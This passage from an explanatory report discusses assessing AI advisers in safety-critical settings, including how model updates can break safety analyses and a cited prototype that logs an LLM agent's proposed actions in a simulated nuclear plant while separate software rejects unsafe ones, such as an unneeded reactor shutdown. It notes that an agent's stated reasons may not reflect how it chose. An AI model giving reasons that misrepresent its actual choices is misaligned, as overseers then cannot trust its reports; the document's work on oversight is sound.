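A new version of the model can invalidate the analysis even if it is more accurate, so testing its accuracy alone is not enough. Suppose an updated plant adviser gives better advice but takes 6 seconds to calculate it instead of 1. The average response to rising pressure then takes 33 of the available 40 seconds, and the chance of an overrun goes up from 1.8 to about 11 per cent.

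The director interviewed for the runway assistant's assessment expected to have a checklist or benchmark that the system must pass whenever developers add new training data, including simulation. That is a sensible minimum, provided the benchmark covers the interaction as well as the predictions. The team should compare how often the old and new versions revise their advice, how quickly they give it, and where they make mistakes. Traceability then lets the team reopen only the steps that changed instead of the whole diagram.

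Assumptions can also fail without an update. Operators may begin to trust the adviser more, or managers may put fewer people on a shift. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) proposes checking such assumptions throughout a system's life. Analysts use two diagrams to examine how the design helps people anticipate events and stay in control in various scenarios, and record the circumstances in which each assumption holds. They repeat this at planned points to update the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use. Between reviews, they look for signals that an assumption may have failed. For the runway assistant, one signal might be a sudden rise in rejected orders when the wind comes from an unusual direction.

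Finding such signals requires good records. *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures* (Park, McComb and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that logs the actions of an AI agent in a simulated nuclear plant. The agent uses a language model to propose an action from a fixed list, and separate software then checks the action and applies or rejects it. The log records the procedure step, the proposed action, the result of the check, any reason for rejection, and the state of the plant before the action. For accepted actions, it also records the state afterward.

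In a demonstration, the software accepted two actions and rejected four that Park and colleagues had chosen because they should fail. One of the four would have shut down the reactor at a step where the procedure didn't call for it, and another would have set a valve to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the log works, but the researchers didn't set out to test whether the agent makes good decisions. The prototype also can't yet fully check whether an action fits the purpose of the current step. The log includes the agent's stated reason for each action, but the researchers warn against treating that reason as a true account of how the model reached its choice.

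"Accepted" in this log means that the checking software allowed the action. For an adviser, the log should also record when the advice appeared, whether the operator opened the explanation, and whether and when they accepted or rejected the advice. It should include the model version so that analysts can compare behaviour before and after an update.

Suppose operators accepted 80 per cent of the plant adviser's recommendations before an update and 95 per cent after it. The advice may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking it. If the typical time from display to acceptance had also fallen from 22 seconds to 8, the operators would hardly have had time to notice the advice, read it and compare it with the plant's readings. The plant should then test operators in the simulator again, with some wrong advice included.
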